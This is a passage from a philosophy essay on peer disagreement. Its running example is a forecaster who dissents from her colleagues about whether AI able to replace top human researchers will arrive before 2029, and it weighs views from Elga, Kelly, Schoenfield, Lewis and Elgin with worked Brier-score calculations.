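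### Whether she could believe it for that reason

The bribery cases are about whether a benefit can justify a belief. Some philosophers have argued that a person can't even reason her way to a belief from its benefits. Fleisher's *Rational Endorsement* cites Nishi Shah and David Velleman for the idea that having truth as its aim is part of what makes something a belief. Shah and Velleman observe that someone who asks herself whether to believe that it is raining finds herself asking whether it is raining, which philosophers call transparency. They explain it by saying that to think of the question as one about *belief* is already to accept that only a true answer would be correct.

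The same seems to apply to credences. When the dissenter asks herself whether to be 15% confident, she has to think about how likely the AI is to arrive before 2029. She may remember that her colleagues would benefit from an opponent, but this doesn't help her answer the question.

Transparency applies only to deliberation, so it doesn't rule out other influences on belief. Loyalty, vanity and money all affect what people believe, presumably including forecasters. A person can also have a reason she is unable to respond to. Someone with an early flight has good reason to be asleep by ten, even if she can't fall asleep by thinking about the flight. Someone who thinks benefits are reasons for belief could say that the dissenter likewise has a reason to believe the forecast, even if thinking about the benefit can't produce the belief.

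Berker credits Bernard Williams with first proposing that beliefs aim at the truth. Williams used the idea to argue that believing at will is impossible in principle. If a person could form a belief just by deciding to, she would know that she could form it whether or not it was true, so she could hardly regard it as her view of how things are. The dissenter would be in this position if she thought "the evidence supports 51%, but I'm at 15% because my colleagues need me there". She seems to be describing a role she has taken on, while her actual credence is 51%.

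Williams's argument depends on the forecaster knowing what she is doing. It doesn't rule out her reaching 15%, or staying there, by a slower route that she later forgets or never notices.

### Letting other people's accuracy count

Some epistemologists, called epistemic consequentialists, think that benefits can be the right kind of reason to believe, as long as they are epistemic. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Consequentialism*, they think roughly that what it is rational or justified to believe depends solely on how good the consequences are. The good they have in mind is usually accurate belief.

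Reliabilism is the form of the view that most easily avoids the bribery cases, but it doesn't help the dissenter. Reliabilists think a belief is justified only if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. According to Ahlstrom-Vij and Dunn's *Why No True Reliabilist Should Endorse Reliabilism* (2020), reliabilists judge a belief by the type of process behind it, and judge the process only by the beliefs it produces directly, so anything the scientist might discover later with her grant is irrelevant. Believing something despite excellent evidence against it is unreliable, so her belief in God is unjustified. But keeping a forecast because one's colleagues need an opponent is also unreliable, since it preserves mistaken forecasts as readily as correct ones. To use Kitcher's examples, it would have kept Priestley loyal to phlogiston as firmly as it kept du Toit loyal to continental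 drift.

Ahlstrom-Vij and Dunn describe this feature of reliabilism to reject it. If justification is valuable only because it leads to true beliefs, they ask, why let it get in the way of true beliefs? Their example is climate change. They think most people on both sides believe whatever suits their political group, which is an unreliable process because the groups contradict one another. Yet the only practical way to persuade deniers may be to exploit this habit, for instance by having experts they see as on their side present the science. A reliabilist who wanted more people to have true beliefs would have to recommend beliefs that, by her own theory, people shouldn't form.

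Ahlstrom-Vij and Dunn instead recommend epistemic utilitarianism, on which people should form beliefs in whatever way promotes true belief across the whole community, even if the process is unreliable. No other form of consequentialism discussed here is as favourable to the dissenter. Believing 15% rather than 51% worsens her expected Brier score by 0.1296, so each of her four colleagues would have to gain at least 0.0324 to make up for this. When someone learns something and responds to it correctly, her expected gain is the average of the squared change in her credence. A gain of 0.0324 therefore corresponds to a change of 18 percentage points, such as an even chance of moving from 51% to 33% or to 69%. Each colleague would have to learn this much because the dissenter *believed* 15%, beyond what they would have learned if she had believed 51% and merely defended the other analysis.

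This standard is hard to meet in a group of five, but it gets easier as the audience grows. With 100 colleagues, changes of less than four points each would meet it. Since the penalty on a single question cannot exceed 1, a large enough audience could make it right for a forecaster to give no credence to something she had watched happen. Epistemic utilitarians also have no obvious reason to stop at beliefs that had good support beforehand. By their reasoning, if a more extreme opponent would be more useful, the dissenter should lower her forecast to 2%, which Lougheed's version rules out. If her group had no dissenter, one of the people at 60% should become one.

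Ahlstrom-Vij and Dunn discuss an objection from the philosopher Julia Driver, who imagines a man called Conrad. Nearly everything Conrad believes is false, and his arguments are so bad that people who talk to him always end up, for good reason, believing the opposite. Driver thinks it would be very odd to call him a good epistemic agent just because he leads others to true beliefs. Ahlstrom-Vij and Dunn agree that Conrad is badly off epistemically, since they think true beliefs are good *for* the people who have them, but they think he can still be doing what he should. If the dissenter is like Conrad, she should keep her 15% forecast, but it is unjustified by a reliabilist's standards, and she is epistemically worse off for holding it.

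Singer (2023), in *Right Belief and True Belief*, defends the view that what we should believe, and what credences we should have, depends on what leads to our having the most accurate ones. *Daniel J Singer, Right Belief and True Belief*, a review in BJPS Review of Books, describes one of Singer's replies to the trade-off cases, which is that they are most convincing against theories of *rational* or *justified* belief. Suppose a fairy will reward someone epistemically for disbelieving an obvious truth. It is absurd to call her disbelief rational, but Singer thinks it is not so absurd to call it right. If so, the group's benefit might make 15% the right credence for the dissenter, if "our" accuracy includes her colleagues' as well as her own. It wouldn't make 15% rational, which is what premise 6 claims.

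Singer's other reply is that Berker goes too far in ruling out every trade-off, because we do seem to permit some. Teaching plausibly provides examples. A teacher may tell a child that electrons circle the nucleus like planets, because this simple falsehood will help the child understand chemistry later. But the teacher is the one making the trade-off, and it justifies the teacher's decision to tell the child this. The child believes it because the teacher said so, which is an ordinary reason for a child to believe something.

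Gélineau (2025), in *The true, the good and the justified*, defends the general idea that beliefs are justified when they are formed in a way that leads to truth, but argues against basing norms of belief on the usefulness of truth to communities. Such norms, he says, could permit trading true beliefs for false ones across a community whenever this was useful. They often wouldn't settle whether a person should believe something or suspend judgement, because the community would do equally well either way. They also wouldn't settle what an isolated person should believe. A forecaster alone on an island with her notes could still be right or wrong to go from 15% to 51% after finding a mistake in her analysis. Epistemic utilitarians can reply that she is a community of one. But then her own accuracy determines what she should believe, and it seems strange that the arrival of other forecasters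 could change what she is justified in believing from the same notes.

### Counting every benefit

Pragmatists about belief go further and allow benefits of any kind to be reasons. According to Fleisher, one of them, Susanna Rinard, denies that pragmatic and epistemic rationality are distinct. On such a view, the scientist may well be rational to believe in God to get the grant, and the benefit to the dissenter's group is a reason for her to hold her 15% forecast, just as any other benefit would be. Pragmatists can also explain why the bribery cases seem so clear by saying that we are used to asking what the evidence supports, and in these cases it plainly doesn't support the belief.

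If benefit to the group can be a reason to believe, Premise 6 becomes much easier to defend, but community value loses its special status. The dissenter's salary, her friendships and her peace of mind would also count, and these could just as easily favour agreeing with everyone. For example, a forecaster whose employer preferred short timelines would have some reason to believe in them.

The pragmatist also has to count the harm that a belief does outside work, because a sincere belief affects everything its owner does. At a credence of 15%, the dissenter would willingly pay $80 for the ticket that pays $100 if the AI does not arrive before 2029, although on her evidence it is worth only $49. The same error would harm her savings and career plans. If she could do the group as much good by believing 51% and working on the other analysis, a pragmatist should tell her to do that. So pragmatism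 supports believing 15% only if the group gains enough from her sincerity to make up for these losses.

Pragmatism also has a drawback for her readers. If a pragmatist tells them that it is rational for her to believe 15%, they learn that the belief is worth having, possibly for reasons that have little to do with AI. They can still ask what her evidence supports, and a pragmatist has no reason to discourage them, but most of them already wanted to know that when they asked for her forecast.

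### Different errors, different beliefs

Magnus tries to show, without treating the benefits of belief as reasons in this way, that scientists who disagree on the same evidence can all be rational. He relies on the idea, which he traces to William James, Richard Rudner and Heather Douglas, that making any judgement of fact involves balancing the risks of different errors, and that the right balance depends on how bad each error would be. Someone who badly wants to know a certain truth may believe it on suggestive evidence, while a more cautious colleague suspends judgement.

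Magnus thinks this can also justify opposite beliefs, because people can care about different truths. In his example, Jane cares more about believing P if it is true than about avoiding the belief if it is false. Sarah feels the same way about Q, which is incompatible with P. He concludes that Jane can rationally believe P and Sarah can rationally believe Q, even with the same evidence.

He gives no numbers, so the ones here are only illustrative. Suppose Jane and Sarah both think there is a 51% chance that the AI will arrive before 2029. For Jane, believing that it will is worth 3 units if she is right and −1 if she is wrong, and having no belief is worth 0. Her expected gain from the belief is 0.51 × 3 − 0.49 × 1 = 1.04. Sarah places the same values on believing that it won't, so her expected gain is 0.49 × 3 − 0.51 × 1 = 0.96. Each does best by holding her own belief, as long as she wouldn't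 expect to gain as much from holding the other's.

So the argument can produce opposite beliefs, but Sarah now believes something she thinks is probably false. Fleisher takes it as a basic assumption about belief that this is irrational. If the stakes were higher, she could believe something she gave only a 10% chance. Magnus admits that people with crazy values could end up with crazy beliefs, but answers that every theory of rationality has a similar problem with people who start from crazy premises. He also requires scientists to be honest about the evidence, so Sarah couldn't deny that it slightly favours Jane. But then her belief is strange, because she would have to say "it won't arrive before 2029, though it probably will".

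In any case, Jane and Sarah have the same credence, and the dissenter's problem is about credence. The costs of error determine how confident someone must be before she believes something outright. They don't obviously affect how confident she should be. It is possible to build them into the Brier score, but the result is odd. If the dissenter counted errors six times as heavily when the AI fails to arrive, her expected penalty would be lowest at

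0.51 / (0.51 + 6 × 0.49) ≈ 0.15

A score with these weights rewards her for stating a number that differs from her credence, so it only seems to give her what she wanted. She had to put 51% into the calculation to get 15% out, and she would still use 51% to decide what to pay for the ticket. The ordinary Brier score doesn't reward forecasters for misstating their credences, which is one reason they use it.

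Rudner's version of the argument may cover slightly more of the dissenter's case. He pointed out that a scientist has to decide whether she has enough evidence even to assign a probability. The dissenter, for example, had to decide when she had checked enough of her assumptions about computing power, and her view of which mistakes would be worse could reasonably have influenced that decision. This influence might explain why her own impression differs from someone else's by a few points, but not how she could know that her total evidence supports 51% and still be at 15%.

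Magnus also limits which values may count, and the limit excludes most of the community value that premise 6 relies on. Jane may consider how good it would be to believe P if P is true and how bad if P is false, but not how much she would value believing P *regardless* of whether it is true, because that would be wishful thinking. Yet most of the benefit that dissent is supposed to bring a group doesn't depend on whether the dissenter is right. Priestley may have helped chemistry despite being wrong, and the dissenter's colleagues would learn from finding her mistake as well as from finding their own.

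Some of the benefit does depend on the truth. If the AI is a long way off, it may be especially valuable that someone already believed so. The dissenter could give this some weight without breaking Magnus's rule. Doing so would help justify an outright belief that the AI won't arrive before 2029, while leaving her credence at 51%. Magnus himself says that nothing guarantees that people's values will match the disagreements their community needs.

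### Choosing not to look

The group's benefit can clearly be a reason for the dissenter when deciding what to do. A reason to *cause* oneself to believe something is a reason for action, and actions can be worth taking for many purposes. The scientist who wants the grant might have good reason to spend a year in a monastery hoping to come to believe in God, even if the grant does not make the belief itself rational. Kitcher's philosopher-monarch had the same sort of reason to keep some chemists less clear-headed, but that gave none of those chemists a reason to believe in phlogiston.

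A forecaster can do something similar by not looking at the consensus. Suppose she finishes her analysis before she knows what anyone else thinks, then doesn't look at other people's forecasts for six months so she can develop it further without their influence. Her 15% may then be entirely rational, because it fits the evidence she has. She avoids the other forecasts because that benefits the group, but she bases the 15% on her own analysis.

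Avoiding her peers' forecasts still makes her own less accurate in expectation. Under the Brier score, looking at them and responding correctly would never raise her expected penalty, and would lower it if there were any chance that they would change her mind. She may think the loss is worth it, just as she might give up a weekend to help a colleague. The method also works only while she doesn't know what her peers think. If she already suspects that most of them would say something like 60%, she has much of the evidence she is trying to avoid, and her credence should reflect it now. A more modest version is to write down her own figure before looking at theirs, which gives the group an independent analysis while she loses almost nothing.

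The dissenter in the running example has already seen the four forecasts. To sincerely believe 15% again without new evidence, she would have to persuade herself, perhaps by rereading only her own analysis and talking mainly to people who agree with it. After a year of this, she might succeed. The benefit to the group could conceivably justify the effort. But the method would have worked equally well if her analysis were wrong, so if she remembered using it, she would have a reason to distrust her belief.

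## How far the dissenter's own evidence lets her hold firm

Leaving aside any benefit to her group, the dissenter can judge whether AI able to replace the best human researchers will arrive before 2029 from her own analysis, her four colleagues' forecasts and whatever she knows about how they reached them. The calculations so far have mostly used 51% as the probability this evidence supports. That figure is the average of the five forecasts, and philosophers disagree about whether she should average them.

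### Counting every peer equally

In *Reflection and Disagreement*, Elga (2007) defends the equal weight view. On this view, someone who learns that another person disagrees with her should set aside her reasoning about the question and ask who she would have expected to be right if they disagreed. If she would have thought them equally likely to be right, she should still think so now, however convincing she finds her own reasoning.

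Elga imagines two friends, equally good at judging horse races, who disagree about which horse won. Suppose one of them could reasonably be 70% confident that she was right. After many such disagreements, she would be very confident that she was the better judge, without ever learning who won a race. Elga thinks this is absurd. AGI forecasters could easily make the same mistake, because they have so few results to check. If the dissenter disagrees with a colleague on 20 questions about the 2030s, and is 70% confident each time that she is right, she will expect to beat him on about 14 of them. He could reach the opposite conclusion in the same way.

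The circumstances of a disagreement can give the dissenter reason to trust her own forecast over a colleague's. Elga imagines a friend who can't think straight in hot weather. If you would have been 80% confident in advance that the friend would be the one who was wrong in a hot-weather disagreement, you should be 80% confident of it when one happens. The dissenter could likewise discount a colleague's 60% forecast if he made it within an hour of a dramatic announcement and she already thought such forecasts unreliable.

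Elga notes that equal weight doesn't in general mean averaging credences. *What is the “Equal Weight View”?*, a 2009 paper, tries several obvious ways of making the idea precise and finds them untenable, so 51% is at best an approximation. *What is the “Equal Weight View”?* (2009) works within a broadly Bayesian framework, and a Bayesian sum shows how badly averaging can go wrong when people have different evidence. Suppose all five forecasters started at 30%. Each of the four peers then found a separate piece of evidence that took them to 60%, multiplying their odds by 3.5, while the dissenter found one that took her to 15%, multiplying hers by about 0.41. If the five pieces are independent, the odds on all of them together are

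(0.3 / 0.7) × 3.5⁴ × 0.41 ≈ 26

which is a probability of about 96%. Averaging makes more sense for people who have read the same material and weighed it differently, as forecasters did with METR's assessment.

Equal weight also seems to require people to give up most of their controversial opinions. Elga replies that real disputes come in clusters. Ann and Beth disagree about abortion, but also about souls, rights and the treatment of dying infants, so Ann doesn't regard Beth as a peer on abortion. A forecaster might say the same of colleagues who disagree with her not only about 2029 but also about staff surveys, computing power and the value of benchmarks. This reply makes it rather easy for like-minded forecasters to ignore everyone else, although Elga thinks equal weight still requires much more deference than most people show. The dissenter in the running example can't use the reply,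 because she does regard her colleagues as peers.

### Whether the original evidence still matters

In a chapter of Feldman and Warfield's *Disagreement* (2010), Thomas Kelly objects that under equal weighting the original evidence no longer matters once everyone has formed an opinion. He imagines two people with the same evidence, which supports 20% confidence in a hypothesis. One is 80% confident and the other 20%. Equal weighting would move both to 50%. Kelly agrees that both may need to move, but finds it implausible that they should move equally far. In another case, two people are 70% and 90% confident when their evidence supports only 30%. They compare opinions and settle on 80%. The equal weight view would count this as reasonable, although each has learned only that someone else made a similar mistake.

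On the right reasons view, which is the opposite extreme, whoever judged the evidence correctly may keep her view, and the other person should switch. Elga found this position in Kelly's earlier work, but Kelly now rejects it in its pure form. He imagines a mathematician who proves a famous conjecture and shows the proof to her colleagues, who examine it independently and all declare it unsound. The proof is sound, but she would be unreasonable to remain practically certain of it. A correct analysis of AGI timelines supports its conclusion much more weakly than a proof does, so the dissenter has even less excuse for ignoring four peers.

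Kelly holds the total evidence view, on which the dissenter should believe whatever the original evidence and the five forecasts together best support. The view gives no formula for combining them. If the evidence about AI actually supports 15%, she should move towards her peers but may be able to stop short of the 51% that equal weighting gives. If it supports 60%, she has misread it and should move past 51% to somewhere close to 60%. Kelly also thinks that peers' opinions count for more as the number of independent peers grows, and when the original evidence is slight. The evidence about AGI is hard to interpret, so the opinions of four independent peers should count for a good deal.

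The dissenter doesn't know which of these situations she is in. Kelly answers that a person who recognises what the evidence supports typically has better grounds for thinking she has judged it correctly than a person who gets it wrong, even if both feel equally sure. Elga would reply that comparing verdicts alone gives the dissenter no sign that she is the one who got it right. Even if Kelly is right about what justifies her, she may have no way to find out which situation she is in.

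Kelly points out that people who disagree can show each other their reasoning, whereas we can't work out which of two thermometers is faulty just from their different readings. Suppose the dissenter finds that her colleagues' 60% forecast depends heavily on what AI company staff say about their own productivity, and that her colleagues have never considered her doubts about those reports. She then has a reason to stay closer to her own 15%. If they considered the same doubts last year and found good answers, she has a reason to move further toward 60%.

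She may also find no mistake on either side. Dellsén and Baghramian write in *Disagreement in Science* that scientists' disagreements rarely result from a simple mistake like those in the philosophers' arithmetic examples. More often they result from differences in method or background assumptions.

### More than one reasonable forecast

Permissivists think that the same evidence can sometimes support more than one credence. Schoenfield's *Permission to Believe* (2014) explains this by differences in epistemic standards, roughly a person's ways of getting from evidence to beliefs. For example, one forecaster might put more weight on recent trends and another on how often such trends have petered out. Schoenfield doubts that general principles of reasoning could pick out a single correct response to every body of evidence. If someone has seen only black ravens, it is hard to believe that rationality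 fixes an exact number of sightings, such as 28, after which she may conclude that all ravens are black.

The philosopher Roger White objects that permissivism makes belief arbitrary. Suppose the evidence permits both believing something and disbelieving it, and one pill produces the belief and another produces the disbelief. If either belief would be rational, why study the evidence rather than take a pill at random? Schoenfield replies that people think their own standards are the most likely to lead them to the truth. Someone deciding whether to take a pill that overrides or replaces her standards will therefore think it less likely to give her a true belief. She can't defend her standards without relying on them, but Schoenfield thinks nobody can.

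*Extreme Permissivism Revisited* (Tokhadze 2022) offers a new version of White's argument against the view that the same evidence can permit both belief and disbelief. Even if the argument succeeds, a milder permissivism might still allow a range of credences. That could let the dissenter choose 45% over 51%, but it would help her much less in defending 15% against 60%.

On Schoenfield's view, disagreement should reduce a person's confidence in her opinion when it suggests she has reasoned irrationally, as when two friends get different answers while splitting a restaurant bill. If both opinions are rational, she may keep hers. The dissenter could then stay at 15%, but she would have to accept that 60% is just as rational. That is awkward if she is trying to persuade her colleagues that they have misread the evidence.

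Forecasters also want to be accurate, and being rational isn't enough for that. They can sometimes test their standards on questions that have already resolved. If people who trust recent trends and people who distrust them have done equally well, the dissenter has independent evidence that her standards are no better than her colleagues'. It would be strange to ignore that evidence just because both approaches are rational. Schoenfield is also less confident about beliefs that people acquire later in life, such as in graduate school, because these may conflict with the standards they already had. Most forecasters presumably formed their views on AGI as adults.

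### Strong modesty

Gregory Lewis, who has worked on catastrophic biological risks, defends a view he calls strong modesty. On this view, the dissenter should give her own impression no more weight than that of any other equally reliable person, and her all-things-considered credence should be whatever an idealised consensus of experts would imply.

Lewis argues from symmetry. Adam is 80% confident that a tree is an oak, and Beatrice is 40% confident. They are peers, equally reliable and each aware of all the other's reasons. A third person, Oliver, knows only their credences and that they are peers, so his best estimate is 60%. Over thousands of similar trees, he would do better by averaging their credences than by favouring either person. Adam and Beatrice also know that they are peers, so Lewis thinks they should say 60% as well.

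This gives Lewis an answer to Kelly's complaint about the original evidence. Adam's 80% already sums up what he makes of the leaves. If he averaged the two credences and then moved back towards 80% because the leaves looked convincing, he would be counting the leaves twice. Kelly could reply that Adam's 80% is only a summary, possibly a bad one, and that Adam can still go back and look at the leaves. But Adam needs to notice something that he or Beatrice got wrong, rather than just feel convinced by the leaves again.

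Lewis also argues that averaging cancels out errors. If forecasters' errors are independent and centred on the truth, the typical error of an average of n forecasts is 1/√n times that of a single forecast, or about 0.45 times for five. But people who read the same reports tend to make the same mistakes. If each pair of errors has a correlation of 0.5, the figure for five forecasters is

√((1 + 4 × 0.5) / 5) ≈ 0.77

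and adding more forecasters of the same kind can never bring it below about 0.71.

Strong modesty also requires deciding who the experts are. Lewis gives the example of someone in the early 1940s who wants to know whether explosives will become vastly more powerful. Explosives experts would probably have said no, while physicists on the Manhattan Project would have said yes. Knowing some physics would have helped that person choose between them. A modest AGI forecaster likewise has to choose between machine-learning researchers, economists, superforecasters and company staff, and can hardly do so without some views about AI. The dissenter also has no obvious reason to count only her four colleagues. The experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave much later dates for AGI, though they were forecasting a different event. If she counted them too, strong modesty might bring her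 forecast back down from 51%.

Critics often mention mavericks who were right when the experts were wrong. Lewis replies that mavericks are more often wrong, and that even people known for being good contrarians seem to be right more often than chance but less than half the time. This is his impression rather than a measured result. He concludes that a good contrarian's dissent should lower our confidence in the consensus, but usually not enough for us to adopt the contrarian's view.

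Another objection is that strong modesty defeats itself, because few experts accept it. Lewis thought most philosophers favoured holding firm, whereas Dellsén and Baghramian report that most writers on the subject favour moving somewhat towards one's peers' views. Strong modesty requires more movement than that, so the objection still has some force. Lewis responds by exempting the rules about modesty from modesty, which he admits is inelegant. Elga makes a similar exception for disagreements about disagreement.

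If everyone deferred, nobody would discover anything new. Lewis proposes that people keep developing and reporting their own impressions, but rely on their all-things-considered credences to decide what to believe.

### When four forecasts come from one source

All these ways of counting opinions must allow for people influencing one another. Kelly discusses the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who noticed that nearly all philosophers of his generation trained at Oxford accepted a distinction between kinds of truth that those trained at Harvard mostly rejected. Cohen concluded that their teachers had swayed them. Kelly argues that a student who believes something because her teacher does adds no evidence beyond the teacher's own opinion.

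If the dissenter's four colleagues all took their 60% from the same forecasting model and never checked its assumptions, they count as one source. Equal weighting of her 15% and their 60% then gives 37.5%, as it did when three of them had copied the fourth. If their 60% came from two independent models, equal weighting would give 45%. If each colleague had separately compared several models and chosen the same one, their agreement would be worth more than a single opinion. The same reasoning applies to anyone who adopts 15% after reading her essay.

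A better forecasting record would be another reason for her to stay closer to 15%. If her record justified giving her forecast twice the weight of the shared model's 60%, her revised forecast would be (2 × 0.15 + 0.60) / 3 = 30%. Nobody has a record of forecasting the arrival of AGI, so she would need to show that success on nearer-term questions carries over to it.

Private evidence could matter more. Suppose she is at 37.5% when she sees confidential company data that her colleagues don't have. If these data are three times as likely if the AI won't arrive before 2029 as if it will, her odds fall from 0.6 to 0.2, or about 17%. The data then justify returning almost to where she started. Lewis warns that most people who think they have private evidence against a consensus are mistaken, often because the experts already know about it and find it weak. If she can share the evidence, she should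 see whether her colleagues change their minds.

These adjustments would be just as reasonable if her colleagues never listened to her and gained nothing from her dissent.

### Why being outnumbered doesn't help

Being one of very few dissenters may make her more useful to the group, as Kitcher's model suggests. But the shortage of dissenters is evidence for her forecast only if it is more likely when the AI arrives after 2029 than when it arrives sooner. The opposite seems more plausible, since more analysts would presumably notice and dissent if the AI were a long way off. Kelly accordingly treats being in a minority of one as a reason for less confidence. If the dissenter had 99 independent peers at 60%, averaging would put her at 59.6%, and she would have even less reason to believe her own forecast, though her dissent might be very valuable to the group.

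It can matter why dissenters are scarce. Most philosophers of religion are theists, but Lewis discounts this because believers may be more likely to choose the subject. People who expect AGI soon may similarly be more likely to take up forecasting it, or to find jobs doing so. If so, the consensus is weaker evidence than it looks, and the dissenter should move less from 15%. But this gives her no reason to go below 15%, because uninformative opinions aren't evidence for the opposite view.

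### What further research could change

The dissenter's research could give her new reasons to hold firm. Suppose she shows that the model behind her colleagues' forecasts counts the effect of extra computing power as an effect of AI assistance. Their 60% would then be much weaker evidence, and she could reasonably return to somewhere near 15% even if they are slow to admit the error. She could also find a mistake in her own analysis and end up at 60%.

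*Disagreement, equal weight and commutativity* (2009) points out that in Elga's framework it can matter whether a person applies equal weight before or after updating on other evidence. Simple averaging has the same defect. Suppose all five forecasters learn of a result that is three times as likely if the AI won't arrive before 2029. If the dissenter has already moved to the average of 51%, the result takes her to about 26%. If everyone first updates separately, she goes to about 6% and her colleagues to 33%, for an average of 28%. The order shouldn't matter, because the evidence is the same in both cases. Averaging the logarithms of the odds avoids the problem, giving about 25% either way.

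She can't count on favourable results before she has them. If her credence is now 51%, she must expect her research to leave it at 51% on average. For example, if she sees a 40% chance that a year's work will lower her credence to 20%, she must expect the other outcomes to leave it at about 72% on average. If she expects the work to lower her credence on average, and thinks she would be right to follow it, her credence should already be below 51%.

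## Accepting a forecast without believing it

Even if her credence ought to be 51%, the dissenter may be able to treat her own forecast as true while she works. People do this in many jobs. A defence lawyer who privately thinks her client is guilty can prepare the whole case on the premise that he is innocent. She looks for people who might have seen him elsewhere and asks who else could have left the fingerprints. Outside work, she might still refuse to let him babysit her children. Philosophers would say she accepts his innocence without believing it.

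### Feeling that a claim is true and using it as a premise

The lawyer is one of L. Jonathan Cohen's examples, and many later writers start from his account of the distinction. According to Alston, in *Belief, Acceptance, and Religious Faith*, Cohen thinks that to believe something is to be disposed to feel that it is true, and that its opposite is false, when one attends to the matter. A person may not have the feeling because she has forgotten or is concentrating on something else, and she can't produce it at will. To accept a claim is to have or adopt a policy of including it among one's premises in some context, "whether or not one feels it to be true". People can adopt such a policy at will, but Cohen thinks it also commits them to whatever they see follows from their premises. A lawyer who accepts that her client was out of town therefore has to accept that somebody else was at the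 scene.

Alston thinks that someone who believes a claim not only feels that it is true but also tends to say yes when asked about it, draw conclusions from it, act on it and be surprised if it turns out false. Someone who merely accepts the claim has most of the same tendencies and mainly lacks the feeling, so belief and acceptance are hard to tell apart from outside. If the dissenter accepted that no AI able to replace the best human researchers will arrive before 2029, a colleague watching her work might see little sign that she didn't believe it.

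Bas van Fraassen uses "acceptance" differently. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructive Empiricism*, he holds that accepting a scientific theory involves believing only that it is empirically adequate, meaning roughly that its claims about observable things are true. A physicist could accept a theory about quarks without believing in quarks, but she would have to believe its predictions about what her instruments will show. This notion doesn't help the dissenter, because the replacement of human researchers is an observable event. To accept a forecast about it in van Fraassen's sense, she would have to believe the forecast.

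Robert Stalnaker uses "acceptance" more broadly, counting belief as its most basic kind. For him, accepting a claim means treating it as true for some reason and ignoring, at least for a while, the possibility that it is false. People may do this to simplify a problem, to be fair to a defendant or to plan for an emergency. *Imprecise Credences and Acceptance* (Lennertz, 2022) quotes an earlier passage in which Stalnaker points out that accepting something false can make an inquiry much easier when the error won't significantly affect the answer. For instance, Newton's laws are good enough to work out where a cannonball will land, although relativity is more accurate.

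Bratman (1992), in *Practical reasoning and acceptance in a context*, puts more weight on context. A person can reasonably accept a claim for one purpose and not for another, while her belief stays the same. His example is someone planning to build a house whose subcontractors have each given her a range of prices. To check whether she can afford the whole project, she accepts that every job will cost the top of its range. If she were betting on the final cost, she would use her best guess instead. The dissenter needs something like this because she wants to use one figure at work and another for everything else.

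### Elgin's two palaeontologists

In *Persistent disagreement* (first published in 2010), Catherine Elgin uses the distinction to defend holding firm. She discusses the philosopher David Lewis, who believed that there are infinitely many worlds as real as ours. She considers Lewis a far better philosopher than she is and can't refute him, but she simply can't believe him. People aren't obliged to do what they can't do, so Elgin concludes that she has no obligation to believe Lewis or even to suspend judgement.

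Elgin thinks ordinary beliefs are no different. When a peer disagrees with us, we don't choose whether our confidence is shaken. So she thinks arguing about whether someone should suspend a belief is like arguing about whether they should be less than six feet tall. We can still call a belief regrettable, as we can the weather, and through education people can influence how they will respond to evidence in future.

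Acceptance, on the other hand, is something people do, so Elgin proposes asking what to accept when peers disagree. She adapts Cohen's definition by requiring that the person's interests be cognitive, which excludes claims accepted for comfort or amusement. In one of her examples, a woman who was badly frightened by a frog as a child can't help feeling that frogs are dangerous, but she accepts that they aren't and lets her toddler wade in a frog pond.

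Elgin argues that suspending acceptance whenever peers disagree would hamper inquiry, even though suspending judgement can look safe. Jack and Jill are palaeontologists and peers. Jack thinks the Neanderthals died out, and Jill thinks they have descendants alive today. Their views on this are tied to their views on Neanderthal tools, communities and resistance to disease, many of which other colleagues dispute. If every palaeontologist stopped using any premise that some peer rejected, they would have very little left to reason from.

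Elgin then appeals to Kitcher's point about the division of labour. If the evidence is equivocal, or if each side can solve problems that the other can't, the community may do better when both sides keep using their own premises, because developing a position is a way of testing it. Jack even has reason to hope that Jill carries on, since she may find the argument that shows him he is wrong. Each can think the other mistaken but not irrational. This tolerance extends only to people who know enough about the subject. Elgin thinks that two people who know almost nothing about economics should drop a disagreement about whether Liberia's use of US currency weakens the dollar.

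AGI forecasting seems to meet Elgin's conditions. The evidence is equivocal, and people who disagree about dates also disagree about much else. Elga took such clusters of disagreement as a sign that the two sides don't regard each other as peers, but Elgin finds that implausible.

### Objections about stubbornness and peerhood

Klaas Kraay defends Elgin's argument in *Elgin's Community-Oriented Steadfastness*, but parts of his defence make her position look less distinctive. Kraay points out that people can be more or less willing to use a premise, so acceptance comes in degrees. Cohen had treated it as all or nothing. If Kraay is right, someone who favours conciliating can say, in Elgin's own terms, that the dissenter should become less willing to use her forecast as a premise. The move from belief to acceptance therefore favours holding firm only once Elgin adds the benefits to the community.

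Elgin complains that people who hold firm in their beliefs are liable to be stubborn, because they can dismiss contrary evidence as misleading. A person who holds firm in what she accepts could do the same. Elgin answers that someone who accepts a claim for the community's sake has to stay open to counter-evidence and perhaps look for it. Kraay thinks Elgin is entitled to add this requirement, but admits in a note that a defender of steadfast belief could add it too. If so, avoiding stubbornness is no reason to prefer acceptance to belief.

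A researcher might also object that she cares more about finding the truth herself than about her community finding it. Kraay replies that Elgin permits people to hold firm but doesn't require it. A dissenter who would rather drop her forecast and work on something else does nothing wrong by Elgin's standards.

In later work, Elgin says that two scientists with the same reasoning abilities can be peers and still disagree because their styles of reasoning differ. Lougheed objects that such people are unlikely to be peers, since the difference in style could explain away their disagreement. For example, if one forecaster habitually extends trends and another looks for whatever could interrupt them, each could put the other's forecast down to a habit she doesn't share.

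But knowing that two people reason differently doesn't tell us which of them reasons better. Kraay borrows a less demanding condition from the philosopher Nathan King, on which the problem arises whenever someone has no reason to think she is better placed to be right than the person who disagrees with her. A dissenter who looks for bottlenecks meets that condition unless she has evidence that people who do so make better forecasts. Lougheed agrees that disagreement remains a serious problem under a looser notion of a peer. He also finds Elgin's argument from the benefits of disagreement attractive, though he rejects what she says about styles.

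### Whether the original question survives

Premise 6 of the argument for holding firm is much easier to defend if it concerns acceptance rather than belief. The premise is then that a group member may rationally keep using a premise if it was reasonable before the disagreement came to light and the group benefits from her continuing to use it. Using a premise is an action, and benefits are ordinary reasons for action. A crossword solver with no good answer to 4 across can sensibly pencil in a word to see how it affects the other clues, as long as she remembers that it's a guess.

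Christensen could agree with all of this, because his complaint was about irrational *confidence*. Kraay quotes it with "acceptance" in place of "belief", as a note acknowledges, and replies that Christensen can't simply assume such acceptances to be irrational. That fairly answers the altered passage, but not Christensen's original claim about belief. So Elgin's argument allows the dissenter to keep working from her forecast, but it doesn't show that her credence may stay at 15%.

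A forecaster who can't choose her credence can still work out what her evidence supports and discover that her credence is far from it. Elgin might answer that it never made sense to ask what the dissenter should believe, since the dissenter can't choose her credence, but that seems too quick. Elgin herself allows that one set of beliefs can be better than another, and forecasters can measure the difference exactly, for example with the Brier score. Anyone who asks for a forecast before moving their savings is also asking for the forecaster's credence, and would learn little from hearing which premises she finds useful.

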